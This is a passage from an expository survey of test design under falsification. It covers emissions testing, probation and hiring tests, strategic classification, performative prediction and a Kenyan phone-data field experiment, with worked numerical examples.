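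The example works well because there are only two attacker types and they are far apart. If the attacker can pretend to have any payoffs, it can imitate a type that is indifferent at 73% or 70%, and the defender would need a similar adjustment for those types. These adjustments can cause large losses. Against an honest attacker who values both targets equally, the best commitment loses 0.5, while guarding the first target slightly too little loses about 1.5. The policy also relies on the impostor continuing to behave like the type it imitates. An impostor that is free to attack the second target at 74% gains 2.22.

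A follower can sometimes compute a good lie more easily than the leader can compute a good defence against lies. In a two-player game, a follower who is free to fake any payoffs can compute the best fake in polynomial time, whichever learning algorithm the leader uses. The leader's best policy against imitation is intractable to compute in some versions of the problem, but a polynomial-time algorithm exists for security games with a finite list of attacker types.

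Lying also reduces the attacker's gains while the defender is still learning. In the example, when the guard is at each target half the time, a lying attacker has to choose the first target and gain 0.5, although the second would bring 1.5. It gives up 1 in that round, then gains an extra 1.5 in every round after the defender settles on the wrong probabilities. An attacker who stays therefore recovers the loss almost at once, but one who appears only once never does.

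This matters for Li and Conitzer's suggestion that testers update their choice of questions as more people take a test. Someone who deliberately missed questions on a familiar topic would make that topic more common in later tests, but would already have lowered their own score. Most individual test takers therefore have little reason to mislead the tester. A coaching company has a reason if it can send a few people to fail the right questions before its paying students sit the exam.

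## Designing a test whose inputs can be falsified

A test taker who memorises leaked answers distorts the results of only a few questions, but a carmaker whose software recognises an emissions test can make the car itself behave differently from the way it does on the road. Designing a test for such an opponent is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules that lead people with private information and their own interests to produce the result the designer wants.

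Much of mechanism design relies on the revelation principle, which states that any result a designer can get from some set of rules is also available from rules that ask people for their information and give them no reason to lie. Suppose a person's best strategy under the original rules is to claim 5 when the truth is 7. The designer can announce new rules that treat a report of 7 exactly as the old ones treated a 5. Lying under the new rules only leads to results the person could have had under the old rules and turned down, so the designer can ignore all rules that induce lies.

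This argument assumes that lying is free. If lying is costly, the new rules save liars that expense, which may attract other people whom it had kept away.

### Perez-Richet and Skreta's model

Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use emissions testing as their main example. The state $s$ of a car is the legal limit minus its true emissions, so the car complies if $s \geq 0$. The regulator knows how states are distributed but not the state of a particular car. The game has three steps:

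1. The designer announces a test $\tau$, which gives each state an approval probability, and can't change it afterwards.
2. The manufacturer, who knows the test, chooses a state $t$ to show it in place of the true state $s$. This costs $\gamma c(t|s)$, which is zero for an honest car and rises with the distance between $s$ and $t$.
3. The test recommends approval with probability $\tau(t)$, and the regulator, who can't see the falsification, approves or rejects the car.

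The manufacturer gets 1 from approval whatever the state, and the regulator gets $s$. Both get 0 from rejection. The designer wants to maximise the regulator's average payoff. A test with two results is enough, because a regulator who can't see the falsification would still use a more detailed report only to approve or reject.

### Raising the pass mark

Suppose states are uniform on $[-1, 1]$ and the cost is $\gamma|t - s|$. A regulator who knew every state would approve only the compliant cars and get $\int_0^1 \tfrac{s}{2}\,ds = 0.25$.

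With $\gamma = 2$, a manufacturer will falsify by up to 0.5, since that costs as much as approval is worth. If the pass mark is at the legal limit, every car above −0.5 passes, and the regulator gets

$$\int_{-0.5}^{1} \frac{s}{2}\,ds = 0.1875.$$

If the pass mark is 0.5 instead, compliant cars below the mark falsify up to it, at a cost of at most 1. Reaching the mark would cost a noncompliant car more than 1, so it does not falsify. All compliant cars pass and no others do, and the regulator gets the full 0.25. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because it makes compliant cars more likely to be approved without doing the same for noncompliant ones.

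The revelation principle would suggest removing the need to falsify and approving every car that honestly shows a state of 0 or more. But a car at −0.1 could then falsify its state to 0 at a cost of 0.2, whereas under the raised mark it had to reach 0.5, at a cost of 1.2. The cost of falsifying separated cars at 0 or above from those below, and the honest version of the test removes that cost.

A fee could replace the expense of falsification. Suppose the regulator approves every car that shows at least 0 but charges a fee of $1 - 2t$ for any car that shows a $t$ below 0.5. A car at −0.1 that shows 0 now incurs 0.2 in falsification expense and a fee of 1, for the same total of 1.2, while compliant cars can show their true state and be exactly as well off as before. So truth-telling is not optimal here partly because the model has no payments. Most earlier work on costly misreporting allows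 payments, and several of those papers give conditions under which truth-telling loses nothing.

Without fees, a test that nobody has a reason to falsify can't let the approval probability rise by more than $\gamma$ per unit of $s$. The best test of this kind approves half the cars at the legal limit. With $\gamma = 2$, its approval probability rises from 0 at −0.25 to 1 at 0.25, and the regulator gets 0.2448. That is much more than the regulator gets with a pass mark at 0, and slightly less than with the raised mark.

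Economists knew before 2022 that the principle could fail in this way. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont pointed this out in 1986 for settings where people either have a piece of evidence or lack it, and Jeffrey Lacker and John Weinberg showed in 1989 that contracts that induce falsification can outperform contracts that prevent it. In *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) draw on work by Roger Myerson to recover a weaker version of the principle. The agent first makes a free report of everything it knows, and the mechanism then assigns it a score to submit. There is always an optimal mechanism in which the agent reports truthfully and submits the assigned score, but that score may be false.

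### The optimal test

The main theorem in the 2022 paper covers every possible test, and the idea behind its proof is simple. Take any test, and let $\hat{s}$ be the state with the highest approval probability, $p$. A noncompliant car at $s$ can always falsify to $\hat{s}$, so the test must leave it an approval probability of at least $p - \gamma c(\hat{s}|s)$. The best a designer can hope for is to hold noncompliant cars to this minimum while compliant cars all get $p$. The following test does so:

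$$\tau(s) = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } s \geq \hat{s} \\ \max\{0,\; p - \gamma c(\hat{s}|s)\} & \text{if } s < \hat{s}. \end{cases}$$

For a car below $\hat{s}$ with a positive approval probability, honesty and falsifying to $\hat{s}$ give the same expected payoff. In the equilibrium that the theorem selects, inputs are falsified for compliant cars but not for noncompliant ones.

The designer still has to choose $\hat{s}$ and $p$. A higher standard $\hat{s}$ makes falsification more expensive for noncompliant cars, so the designer raises it until reaching it is only just worthwhile for a car exactly at the legal limit, or until the standard is at the top of the range. If the average state is zero or more, $p$ is always 1. With $\gamma = 2$, the rule gives $2\hat{s} = 1$, so the standard is 0.5, as in the example, and a simple pass mark at that level does as well as the full formula.

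With $\gamma = 0.8$, falsification is too cheap for that. Even the worst car can show 0 for a cost of 0.8, so a pass mark at the legal limit approves everything and the regulator gets 0, the same as with no test. The theorem now puts the standard at 1, the top of the range. A plain pass mark at 1 would still admit every car above −0.25, for a payoff of 0.2344. The optimal test gives noncompliant cars between −0.25 and 0 an approval probability of

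$$1 - 0.8(1 - s) = 0.2 + 0.8s.$$

A car at −0.1 has a 12% chance if it is honest. Falsifying up to 1 would cost 0.88 and bring certain approval, for the same net gain of 0.12, so the car has no reason to do it. The regulator's payoff is

$$0.25 + \int_{-0.25}^{0} \frac{s\,(0.2 + 0.8s)}{2}\,ds \approx 0.2490.$$

| Test | Regulator's payoff at $\gamma = 2$ | At $\gamma = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark at the legal limit | 0.1875 | 0 |
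| Best test that nobody has a reason to falsify | 0.2448 | 0.2174 |
| Pass mark at the raised standard | 0.2500 | 0.2344 |
| Optimal test | 0.2500 | 0.2490 |

The theorem places two conditions on the cost, and $\gamma|t - s|$ meets both. One long upward falsification must cost no more than two shorter ones that add up to it, which rules out a cost equal to the square of the distance. And moving a car from the legal limit to the top of the range must cost at least as much as moving it to the bottom, unless $c$ is already 1 or more at the top. (The paper's discussion of intermediate costs prints the approval probability of noncompliant cars as $\gamma(1 - c)$, which would be negative in this example. The theorem itself gives $1 - \gamma c$.)

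When the average car is noncompliant and falsification costs are low, the optimal test also rejects some compliant cars. Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate this with states uniform between −3 and 2, $\gamma = 1$ and a falsification cost of $|t-s|/(1+|t-s|)$. The best $p$ is 0.8. Raising it to 1 would increase the approval probability of every car above −2 by 0.2, which gains nothing because those cars' states average zero. It would also give cars below −2 some chance of approval, which is a loss.

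#### What the optimal test asks of manufacturers

With $\gamma = 0.8$, manufacturers have to falsify for practically every compliant car, since the standard is a state that almost no car really has. If the manufacturers of compliant cars were honest, the regulator would get only 0.182. These manufacturers are indifferent between honesty and falsification, so the result depends on which they choose. The designer can give them a reason to prefer falsification by rejecting every car that shows a state between 0 and 1, but a scrupulous manufacturer with a compliant car would then always fail.

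Manufacturers also do worse in the example when they can falsify than when the regulator knows every state. A manufacturer would expect 0.5 if the regulator had full information, but under the optimal test it expects 0.375 at $\gamma = 2$ and 0.3125 at $\gamma = 0.8$. Its lowest expected payoff is 0.25, at $\gamma = 1$. As falsification becomes costlier, the regulator gains until it has full information, but manufacturers can gain or lose.

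"Optimal" in the theorem therefore means optimal for the regulator alone. The best honest test leaves manufacturers with a payoff of 0.5 at either cost level. At $\gamma = 2$, it would raise their average payoff by 0.125 and lower the regulator's by about 0.005, so a designer would prefer it if they gave the manufacturers' payoff a twentieth of the weight of the regulator's. At $\gamma = 0.8$, the weight would have to be about a sixth. The case for a test that people have to cheat on is strong only when the designer cares very little about their losses from cheating.

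### Free falsification, with and without detection

If falsification is free and undetectable, no test provides any information. Every manufacturer shows whichever state is most likely to be approved, so all cars have the same chance of approval. In the example, the regulator's best payoff for any $\gamma$ up to 0.5 is $5\gamma/12$, which falls to zero as the cost does. A more elaborate formula can't help, because the designer has only the cost of falsifying to work with.

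Detection gives the designer a second way to discourage falsification. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that the regulator learns the manufacturer's falsification strategy before deciding, but not the state of each car. The regulator can then adjust how it interprets each test result based on the amount of falsification, and the designer can arrange the results so that this adjustment hurts the manufacturer.

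Suppose a third of all cars are good, worth 1 to the regulator, and the rest are bad, worth −1. Falsification is free but visible, and a manufacturer can only make bad cars look good. Under a simple pass-or-fail test, the manufacturer disguises half of its bad cars. Half of the cars that pass are then good, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them, and its average payoff is 0. Now add a middle grade:

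| | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that looks good | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Car that looks bad | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

If the manufacturer is honest, half of the cars with the middle grade are good, which is just enough for the regulator to approve them. In total it approves 4/9 of all cars. If the manufacturer disguises any bad cars, more of them get the middle grade, because cars that look good receive it twice as often as cars that look bad. The regulator then rejects every car with that grade. The manufacturer can instead disguise half of its bad cars and rely on the high grade, but that also gets only 4/9 of the cars approved. Since it gains nothing by cheating, it stays honest, and the regulator's payoff is 2/9, two thirds of what it would get with full information.

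In this two-state model, the optimal test uses a continuous range of grades and always achieves at least half the value of full information, even when falsification costs nothing. In Perez-Richet and Skreta's calculations, a test with three grades achieves at least 80% of the optimal test's value. In the model with many states, they combine a middle grade with productive falsification and again get useful information when falsification costs nothing.

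These results assume perfect detection, and they matter only if the regulator judges each test result on its merits. A regulator that could commit to rejecting any manufacturer caught falsifying would deter all falsification with an ordinary pass mark. When falsification is hidden, the regulator gains nothing from being able to commit to an approval rule as well as a test.

### Tests that change over time

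So far, the designer has announced one test and kept to it. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who can revise the test at any moment. A worker on probation is either good or bad. Good workers always work hard, while a bad one can either shirk at no cost or imitate a good worker at a cost of $c$ per unit of time. The employer chooses the rate $a$ at which hard work produces a pass and the rate $b$ at which shirking produces a fail. The employer hires the worker after a pass and dismisses them after a fail. Probation costs the employer money for as long as it lasts.

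The employer learns something only while the bad worker shirks, because imitation makes both types produce the same results. The tests must therefore satisfy

$$a(H - V) + b(V - F) \leq c,$$

where $H$ is the value to the worker of being hired, $F$ the value of being fired, and $V$ the value of the bad worker's current prospects. The left side is what imitation gains, through a better chance of passing and a smaller chance of failing. Cetemen and Dilmé treat the inequality as a budget for information. With $H = 1$, $F = -1$ and $c = 1.6$, a bad worker whose prospects are worth −0.8 has little to lose from a fail, so the employer can test for failures alone at a rate of up to 8, but for passes alone only at 0.89. If his prospects are worth −0.2, the limits are 2 for failures and 1.33 for passes.

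The best test changes during the probation because $V$ does. Cetemen and Dilmé find that the employer almost always looks for only one kind of result at a time. In one of their numerical cases, with the same $H$, $F$ and $c$, the balance point is a probability of about 34% that the worker is good, as the employer sees it. Below that point, she looks only for failures. Each day without one makes her more confident, until she reaches 34% and tests for both results at equal rates. Above it, she looks only for passes, and the lack of one lowers her confidence to the same level. If she starts out very doubtful or very confident, she fires or hires at once. With imitation costs of 1 or less, no test that deters a bad worker from faking results is worth the delay, so she always decides immediately.

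The tests become less intense as the employer approaches the balance point. A month without a failure is therefore weaker evidence late in the probation than early on, even though the employer's aims have not changed.

An employer who can commit to a whole plan in advance instead keeps the test constant for as long as the probation lasts. One plan that can be optimal is to look only for passes and never fire anyone for lacking one. A bad worker then expects permanent probation, which is worth 0 to him, so the employer can test for passes at a rate of 1.6. Without commitment, his prospects at the balance point are worth −0.44, and the limit for passes alone is 1.11. Promising not to fire him makes him less eager to fake a pass. But the promise is hard to keep, because after a long time without a pass, the employer is almost certain that the worker is bad, and she is still paying for his probation.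 If he expects her to give up and fire him, his prospects are worse and faking becomes more tempting.

Even the employer without commitment must hire after a pass and fire after a fail. Cetemen and Dilmé report that without this restriction, their equilibria still hold for some parameters, but for others the players randomise. Their uniqueness result also covers only strategies that depend on the employer's current belief about the worker.

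### Tests with more than one criterion

When a test has two criteria, the designer must also decide in what order to check them. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) consider a principal who wants to select as many qualified applicants as possible without ever selecting an unqualified one. Before each test, applicants can change the attributes they present, at a cost equal to the distance between the old and new attributes. Being selected is worth 1 to them.

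One example is a company hiring a senior scientist. Let $x$ be managerial experience above the required minimum and $y$ scientific experience, and suppose the company wants $x \geq 0$ and $y \geq x$. An applicant at $(0, -1.2)$ has enough managerial experience but too little scientific experience. To pass both tests at once, he would have to fake a profile at $(0, 0)$, a distance of 1.2 from his real one, which is too far to be worthwhile. If the company checks management first, he passes that test honestly. He can then pass the second test by moving a distance of only 0.85, to a fake profile with less managerial experience and more scientific experience than he has.

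Checking the criteria one at a time therefore makes cheating easier, yet Qiu and Shan prove that a fixed order is optimal when applicants only misrepresent themselves. The company has to set stricter tests under any procedure, and stricter tests also shut out some qualified applicants. Suppose it moves both requirements inwards by a distance of 1, the furthest that any applicant would be willing to move. An applicant at $(1, 1.3)$ is qualified but no longer meets the raised science requirement. Passing both tests together would mean moving 1.11, which is too far, but passing them in sequence takes a total of only 0.79. Testing in sequence lets such applicants back in, and the stricter tests still keep the unqualified out.

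If applicants really acquire the attributes, strict tests are unnecessary, because anyone who meets the true criteria when tested is qualified. But an applicant might gain one attribute for the first test and let it lapse while working on the second. Testing both attributes at once prevents this and gives the company its ideal result. Testing them in a random order can work as well under mild conditions, because an applicant who doesn't know which test comes first may prefer to prepare for both.

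The company can also reach its ideal result in the misrepresentation case if it lets applicants choose between two procedures before the tests begin. Each procedure admits some qualified applicants whom the other would miss, and neither admits anyone unqualified. As in Perez-Richet and Skreta's 2024 paper, a free message is useful alongside the costly one.

### When gaming ability is private

The designers in the emissions, probation and hiring examples all know what a given falsification would cost. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, drop that assumption. Each agent has a natural level $\eta$, which the designer wants to estimate, and a private gaming ability $g$. The designer observes $x$ and uses the estimate $\beta x + \beta_0$. The more weight $\beta$ the designer puts on $x$, the more agents inflate it:

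$$x = \eta + m\beta g,$$

where $m$ measures how easy the data are to manipulate. If everyone had the same $g$, all the readings would rise by the same amount and the designer could subtract it. With different abilities, a high $x$ may mean a high natural level or a talent for gaming.

Suppose $\eta$ and $g$ are uncorrelated, both have a variance of 1, and $m = 1$. With the best choice of $\beta_0$, the average squared error is

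$$(1 - \beta)^2 + \beta^4.$$

The first term is the error from ignoring real differences between agents, and the second is the error from gaming. A designer who measured $x$ before announcing any rule would find that it equals $\eta$ and set $\beta = 1$. The error would then be 1, the same as from ignoring the data. A designer who keeps re-estimating the relationship and adjusting the weight will settle at 0.68, where the weight matches the data it produces, with an error of 0.318. The best weight is lower, at 0.59, with an error of 0.289.

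Reducing the weight slightly from 0.68 does almost no harm to the estimate for a given set of data, because 0.68 is already the best fit. It also reduces gaming, which makes the data more accurate. The designer has to commit to the lower weight, because once agents have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best fit to their data is 0.74, and switching to that will bring the gaming back. Competition makes this commitment harder to keep, since a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to banks that didn't.

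Gaming ability matters differently in the emissions model because the decision is pass or fail. Falsification does damage there even though the regulator knows what it costs. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a higher $x$ always brings a better result, so gaming doesn't change the order of agents with equal gaming ability. A manufacturer who needs only a pass has no reason to go beyond the pass mark, so good and bad cars bunch together at that mark.

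Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules and assume the designer wants to know only $\eta$. An employer may also value what the paper calls gaming ability, for instance if skill at preparing for a test is useful on the job. If the employer values this ability enough, the advice to underuse the data can reverse.

### What the designer has to know

The optimal emissions test depends heavily on the cost of falsification, but small errors in estimating it do little harm. A pass mark of 0.5 is ideal if $\gamma = 2$. If $\gamma$ is actually 1.6, cars as low as −0.125 pass and the regulator's payoff is 0.246 instead of 0.25. If it is 0.8, cars as low as −0.75 pass and the payoff drops to 0.109. A designer could try to learn the costs from past behaviour. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) proposes a method, related to work on strategic classification, for finding the agents most willing to game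 a payment rule. It allows willingness to differ between agents but assumes that they all face the same cost function.

The mix of cars affects the optimal test only when the average car is noncompliant and falsification is cheap, since the designer then has to decide how many compliant cars to reject. When falsification is expensive, the best pass mark depends only on the cost of getting a car at the legal limit to that mark. Frankel and Kartik's designer needs to know more about the distribution, because the best weight depends on how much natural levels and gaming abilities vary and how they are correlated.

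All these models also assume that agents can change the test's inputs but not the test itself. A higher standard works because a bad car is further from meeting it than a good one. If a manufacturer could instead edit the reading for a flat fee of 0.5, showing 1 would cost no more than showing 0, and every car would pass at any standard.

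## Scores that change the population they measure

The designers in the last section mostly knew what falsification would cost and how the true states varied, but a bank that sets credit scores usually has only past records, collected before anyone had a reason to change their behaviour. Once the bank uses the score, people respond to it, and the old records are no longer a good guide to current applicants.

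### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children do better at school when their parents own more books. A school could choose its pupils by the number of books their parents own, but parents could then fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues model the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. A classifier $f$ gives each profile $x$ a value of 1 (accept) or −1 (reject), and $h(x)$ is the correct value.

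1. The Jury publishes $f$.
2. The Contestant has a profile $x$, which comes at random from a known population, and changes it to $\Delta(x)$ at a cost of $c(x, \Delta(x))$.
3. The Contestant gets $f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$. The Jury gets the probability that $f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)$.

The Contestant gains 2 by going from rejection to acceptance, so it will change a rejected profile whenever it can get an accepted one for less than that. The strategic maximum is the best accuracy the Jury can achieve against such a Contestant.

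Suppose a book costs 0.02, every number of books is equally common, and a child will do well if and only if the family originally owned more than 150. A family will buy up to 99 books to get its child in. If the pass mark is 151, every child whose family started with at least 52 books gets in. Raising the mark to 250 admits exactly the children whose families started with more than 150, as with the raised pass mark in the emissions test. Unlike in the emissions test, the Jury here may have to find the right mark using only the cost function and a sample of labelled examples.

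#### Costs that make the problem easy

Hardt and colleagues solve the problem for separable costs, which have the form

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}.$$

This covers any case where each profile has a fixed value and the Contestant's cost of moving between two profiles is the difference in their values. If the lowest $c_2$ among accepted profiles is $s$, getting accepted is worthwhile for everyone with $c_1(x) > s - 2$ and for nobody else. Any classifier, however complicated, therefore accepts the people above some threshold, and the Jury can get the same result with a pass mark on $c_2$. The algorithm tries at most one mark per example, plus the option of rejecting everyone. It works out who would reach each mark and returns the option with the fewest errors.

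This takes polynomial time even if $h$ is too complicated to learn efficiently. But the algorithm is only guaranteed to get close to the strategic maximum, which may be low. Suppose the school also records whether a family owns a piano, and a piano costs as much as 100 books. With separable costs, a family can swap its piano for 100 books at no net cost. If success depends on books alone, no algorithm can tell the two kinds of family apart.

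The bound on the number of examples is also loose. It requires about 400,000 examples to come within ten percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence. A standard bound for estimating a single threshold gives the same guarantee with about 3,500.

#### Costs that make it hard

Any cost function on a finite population can be written as the minimum of $k$ separable cost functions, for some $k$. The Jury must then choose $k$ pass marks together, and the running time of the extended algorithm grows like $m^k$ for $m$ examples. With 1,000 examples and $k = 5$, that is $10^{15}$ combinations.

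Hardt and colleagues prove that, for general costs, computing the strategic maximum to within $1/|X|^\eta$ is NP-hard, where $|X|$ is the size of the population and $\eta$ is any positive constant. This holds even if the Jury knows everyone's correct label and the cost behaves like a distance, meaning that it is the same in both directions and a detour never reduces it. Accepting a profile lets in everyone within a distance of 2, so the Jury needs a set of profiles whose neighbourhoods include the good contestants and avoid the bad ones. The permitted error shrinks as the population grows, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast algorithm that is always within, say, 5%.

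A Jury might settle for a local optimum, a classifier that no small change would improve. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even this cannot be found in polynomial time unless P = PLS. PLS is a class of problems in which step-by-step improvement always ends at a local optimum but may take exponentially many steps. Most computer scientists expect some of these problems to have no fast solution.

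### Gaming and real improvement

The Jury's payoff depends on the original profile, so the model treats every change as gaming, which is right if the new books go unread. But if parents read them to their children and this helps the children do better, a family that buys enough books to reach 151 really does qualify. The simple mark of 151 is then correct, and a mark of 250 makes families buy books they don't need.

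The school's old records show that children with more books do better, but not whether giving a family more books would help. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt make this point in the title of their paper, *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. One response is to score people only on things that cause the outcome, so that any effort to raise the score is useful. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) point out in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* that this can make predictions less accurate, since many good predictors aren't causes.

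Another response is to audit for gaming. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as missing from the standard model. In the school example, suppose the school investigates half of the families it accepts and fines any that bought unread books to get in 4. The expected fine for those families is 2, which cancels the benefit of acceptance. The school can then keep the mark at 151, so qualified families don't have to buy anything, as many of them would if the mark were 250.

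### Performative prediction

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts even when nobody is trying to pass a test. If a forecast of petrol shortages makes drivers fill their tanks, the forecast helps cause the shortage. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of such cases, which includes strategic classification.

Let $\theta$ be the model in use, $D(\theta)$ the distribution of data that results from using it, and $\ell(z; \theta)$ the loss on a data point $z$. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

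$$PR(\theta) = E_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that it brings about:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

$D$ changes with $\theta$ in the first definition but stays at $D(\theta_S)$ in the second. A designer who retrains a stable model on newly collected data will get the same model again.

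Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three quantities:

- Sensitivity $\varepsilon$: if the model moves by a distance $d$, the data move by at most $\varepsilon d$ on average.
- Smoothness $\beta$: if a data point moves by $d$, the slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta d$.
- Strong convexity $\gamma$: if the model moves by $d$, the slope of the loss changes by at least $\gamma d$.

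Now compare two models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the average loss differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The best fits to the two sets of data can therefore be at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

every round of retraining brings the two models closer together by at least a fixed proportion. Retraining then converges to a single stable model from any starting point. (The condition doesn't apply directly to the Jury's game, because a count of errors is neither smooth nor convex. It applies to the smoother losses that designers often minimise instead.)

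#### A fixed point that retraining can't reach

Suppose a forecaster predicts how far petrol demand will exceed normal. If the forecast is $\theta$, the actual excess averages $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. With squared error as the loss, the best fit is the average of the data, so retraining replaces $\theta$ with $1 + \varepsilon\theta$. Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, and retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1.

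If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, each extra unit in the forecast causes half a unit of panic buying. If the first forecast is 0, the next ones are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, and they converge to 2.

Now suppose the forecast is of traffic on a road, and drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high. With $\varepsilon = -1.5$, a forecast of 0.4 is stable, because $1 - 1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$. But retraining from 0 gives 1, −0.5, 1.75 and −1.625, each 1.5 times as far from 0.4 as the forecast before it. So a search can fail to find a stable target even when one exists.

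Other methods succeed on the same problem. If the forecaster moves only a fifth of the way to the new average each time, the forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and so on, converging to 0.4. A forecaster who knows that the response is linear needs only two trials. A forecast of 0 leads to an average of 1 and a forecast of 1 leads to −0.5, and on the line through these two points, the forecast equals the average at 0.4. Retraining fails because it treats each new set of data as fixed and doesn't account for how the data respond to the forecast.

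### Stable models that aren't optimal

In the forecasting example, the stable model is also the optimal one. If $v$ is the variance of demand, the performative risk is

$$v + (1 + \varepsilon\theta - \theta)^2.$$

The forecaster can't affect $v$, and the second term is zero exactly when the forecast equals the average that it produces.

This changes if a higher forecast also makes demand more erratic. Let $\varepsilon = 0.5$ again, and let the standard deviation of demand be $\theta/2$. The risk is now $\theta^2/4 + (1 - \theta/2)^2$, which has a minimum of 0.5 at $\theta = 1$. Retraining still leads to 2, where the risk is 1. A forecaster who starts at 1 will see demand averaging 1.5 and conclude that a forecast of 1.5 would halve the loss to 0.25. But once the new forecast is in use, the loss rises to 0.625. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, warn that stable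 models can be far from optimal, and propose minimising the performative risk directly.

The school can have several stable pass marks, and retraining may settle on a bad one. Suppose the school starts with a mark of 151. Each year it sees how many books families report and how all the children did, and it changes the mark only if another would fit the new data better. In the first year, everyone who started with 52 to 151 books reports 151. Only one in a hundred of these families is qualified, so a mark of 152 fits better. The mark keeps rising by one book a year until it reaches 200. By then half the families at the mark are qualified, so raising it no longer seems to help. The school stops there and keeps admitting the unqualified families who started with 101 to 150 books. The perfect mark of 250 is also stable, but retraining from 151 never reaches it.

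In the last section, Frankel and Kartik's designer settled on a stable weight that was higher than the best one. That calculation set $m$, the ease of manipulation, to 1. If $m$ is above 2, repeated re-estimation doesn't settle on a weight. At $m = 3$, a designer who starts with a weight of 1 ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. The error is over 5 in the rounds with the high weight, compared with 1 if the designer ignored the data and 0.56 at the best weight, 1/3.

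A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen. Multicalibration requires this within many subgroups as well. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to efficiently find predictors that pass such tests on the data their own predictions bring about, but also that a predictor can pass them and still have the highest possible performative risk.

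As an extreme example, suppose forecasts of bank failure are entirely self-fulfilling, so that a forecast of probability $p$ causes a bank to fail with probability $p$. Every forecast is then calibrated. The average squared error is $p(1 - p)$, which is zero for a forecast of 0 or 1 and highest at 0.5. Depositors would prefer a forecast of 0 to one of 0.5, but a forecaster judged only on calibration would have no reason to.

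### Who adapts faster

In the models so far, people respond fully to each rule before the designer changes it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers what happens if the designer is faster. A spammer facing a filter that stays in place for months should write messages that get past the current filter. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammer changes messages only once a week, the spammer should write messages that will still get through after the filter has reacted to them.

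The slower side therefore becomes the leader. Zrnic and colleagues call a designer proactive if it updates more slowly than the agents and reactive if it updates faster. They prove that, with a large enough difference in speed and suitable learning methods, the two sides reach the equilibrium in which the slower one commits first. Some ride-sharing drivers have led in this way by logging off together to create a shortage, waiting for the pricing algorithm to raise fares, and then logging back on.

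Reacting can be better for both sides. Suppose inflating a score by $a$ takes effort worth $a^2/2$, and each point of the score is worth 1. If the designer commits to subtracting 1 from every score, each applicant inflates by exactly 1, spends effort worth 0.5 and ends up with the same score as without inflation. If the designer instead measures the average inflation and subtracts it straight away, applicants who choose $a$ together will choose 0. The designer's estimates are equally good in both cases, but the second spares each applicant the effort. Zrnic and colleagues prove a stronger result for logistic regression, a standard method of classification, when people can change their features but not their true labels: both sides are better off if the people being classified move first and the designer reacts.

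This example depends on the agents acting together. Zrnic and colleagues treat the agents' behaviour as a single aggregate choice, which suits a large spammer or a coordinated group of drivers. One loan applicant among a million has no effect on the next retraining, so still gains by inflating the score.

### A field test in Kenya

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on review spam from a Brazilian social network, simulating the gaming because the records already existed. The algorithm beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the cost function was partly wrong. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report what they believe is the first test with people who had real incentives to manipulate the score.

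Their method fits a linear rule to the data that the rule is expected to bring about. If a person's natural behaviour is $x_i$ and the rule puts weights $w$ on it, the person shifts to $x_i + C_i^{-1}w$, where the matrix $C_i$ describes how costly each behaviour is for that person to change. The designer chooses the weights that best predict the outcome after this shift. (Björkegren and colleagues say that their quadratic costs are separable in Hardt and colleagues' sense. They aren't, because the cost of a move can't be split into a part that depends only on the start and a part that depends only on the end.)

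In a simulation with three behaviours, an ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. When retrained, the rule alternated between high and low weights on the behaviour that was easiest to change, and after 1,000 rounds its error was still swinging between about 1,100 and 8,400. The manipulation-resistant rule had an error of 7 whether or not people responded to it. An earlier version of the study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), used a similar simulation but pooled the data from all past rounds, which damped the swings. The retrained rule then came close to the resistant one, but only after about a thousand rounds.

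#### Design

In the experiment, 1,557 people in Kenya installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those of digital lenders, which use such data to decide whom to lend to.

For the first 19 weeks, the researchers measured the costs of changing behaviour. Each week, they randomly assigned participants either to a control group or to a payment for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. Sending texts was easy to change. By the study's measure, making calls was about 14 times as costly to change, and receiving calls was more than twice as costly to change as making them.

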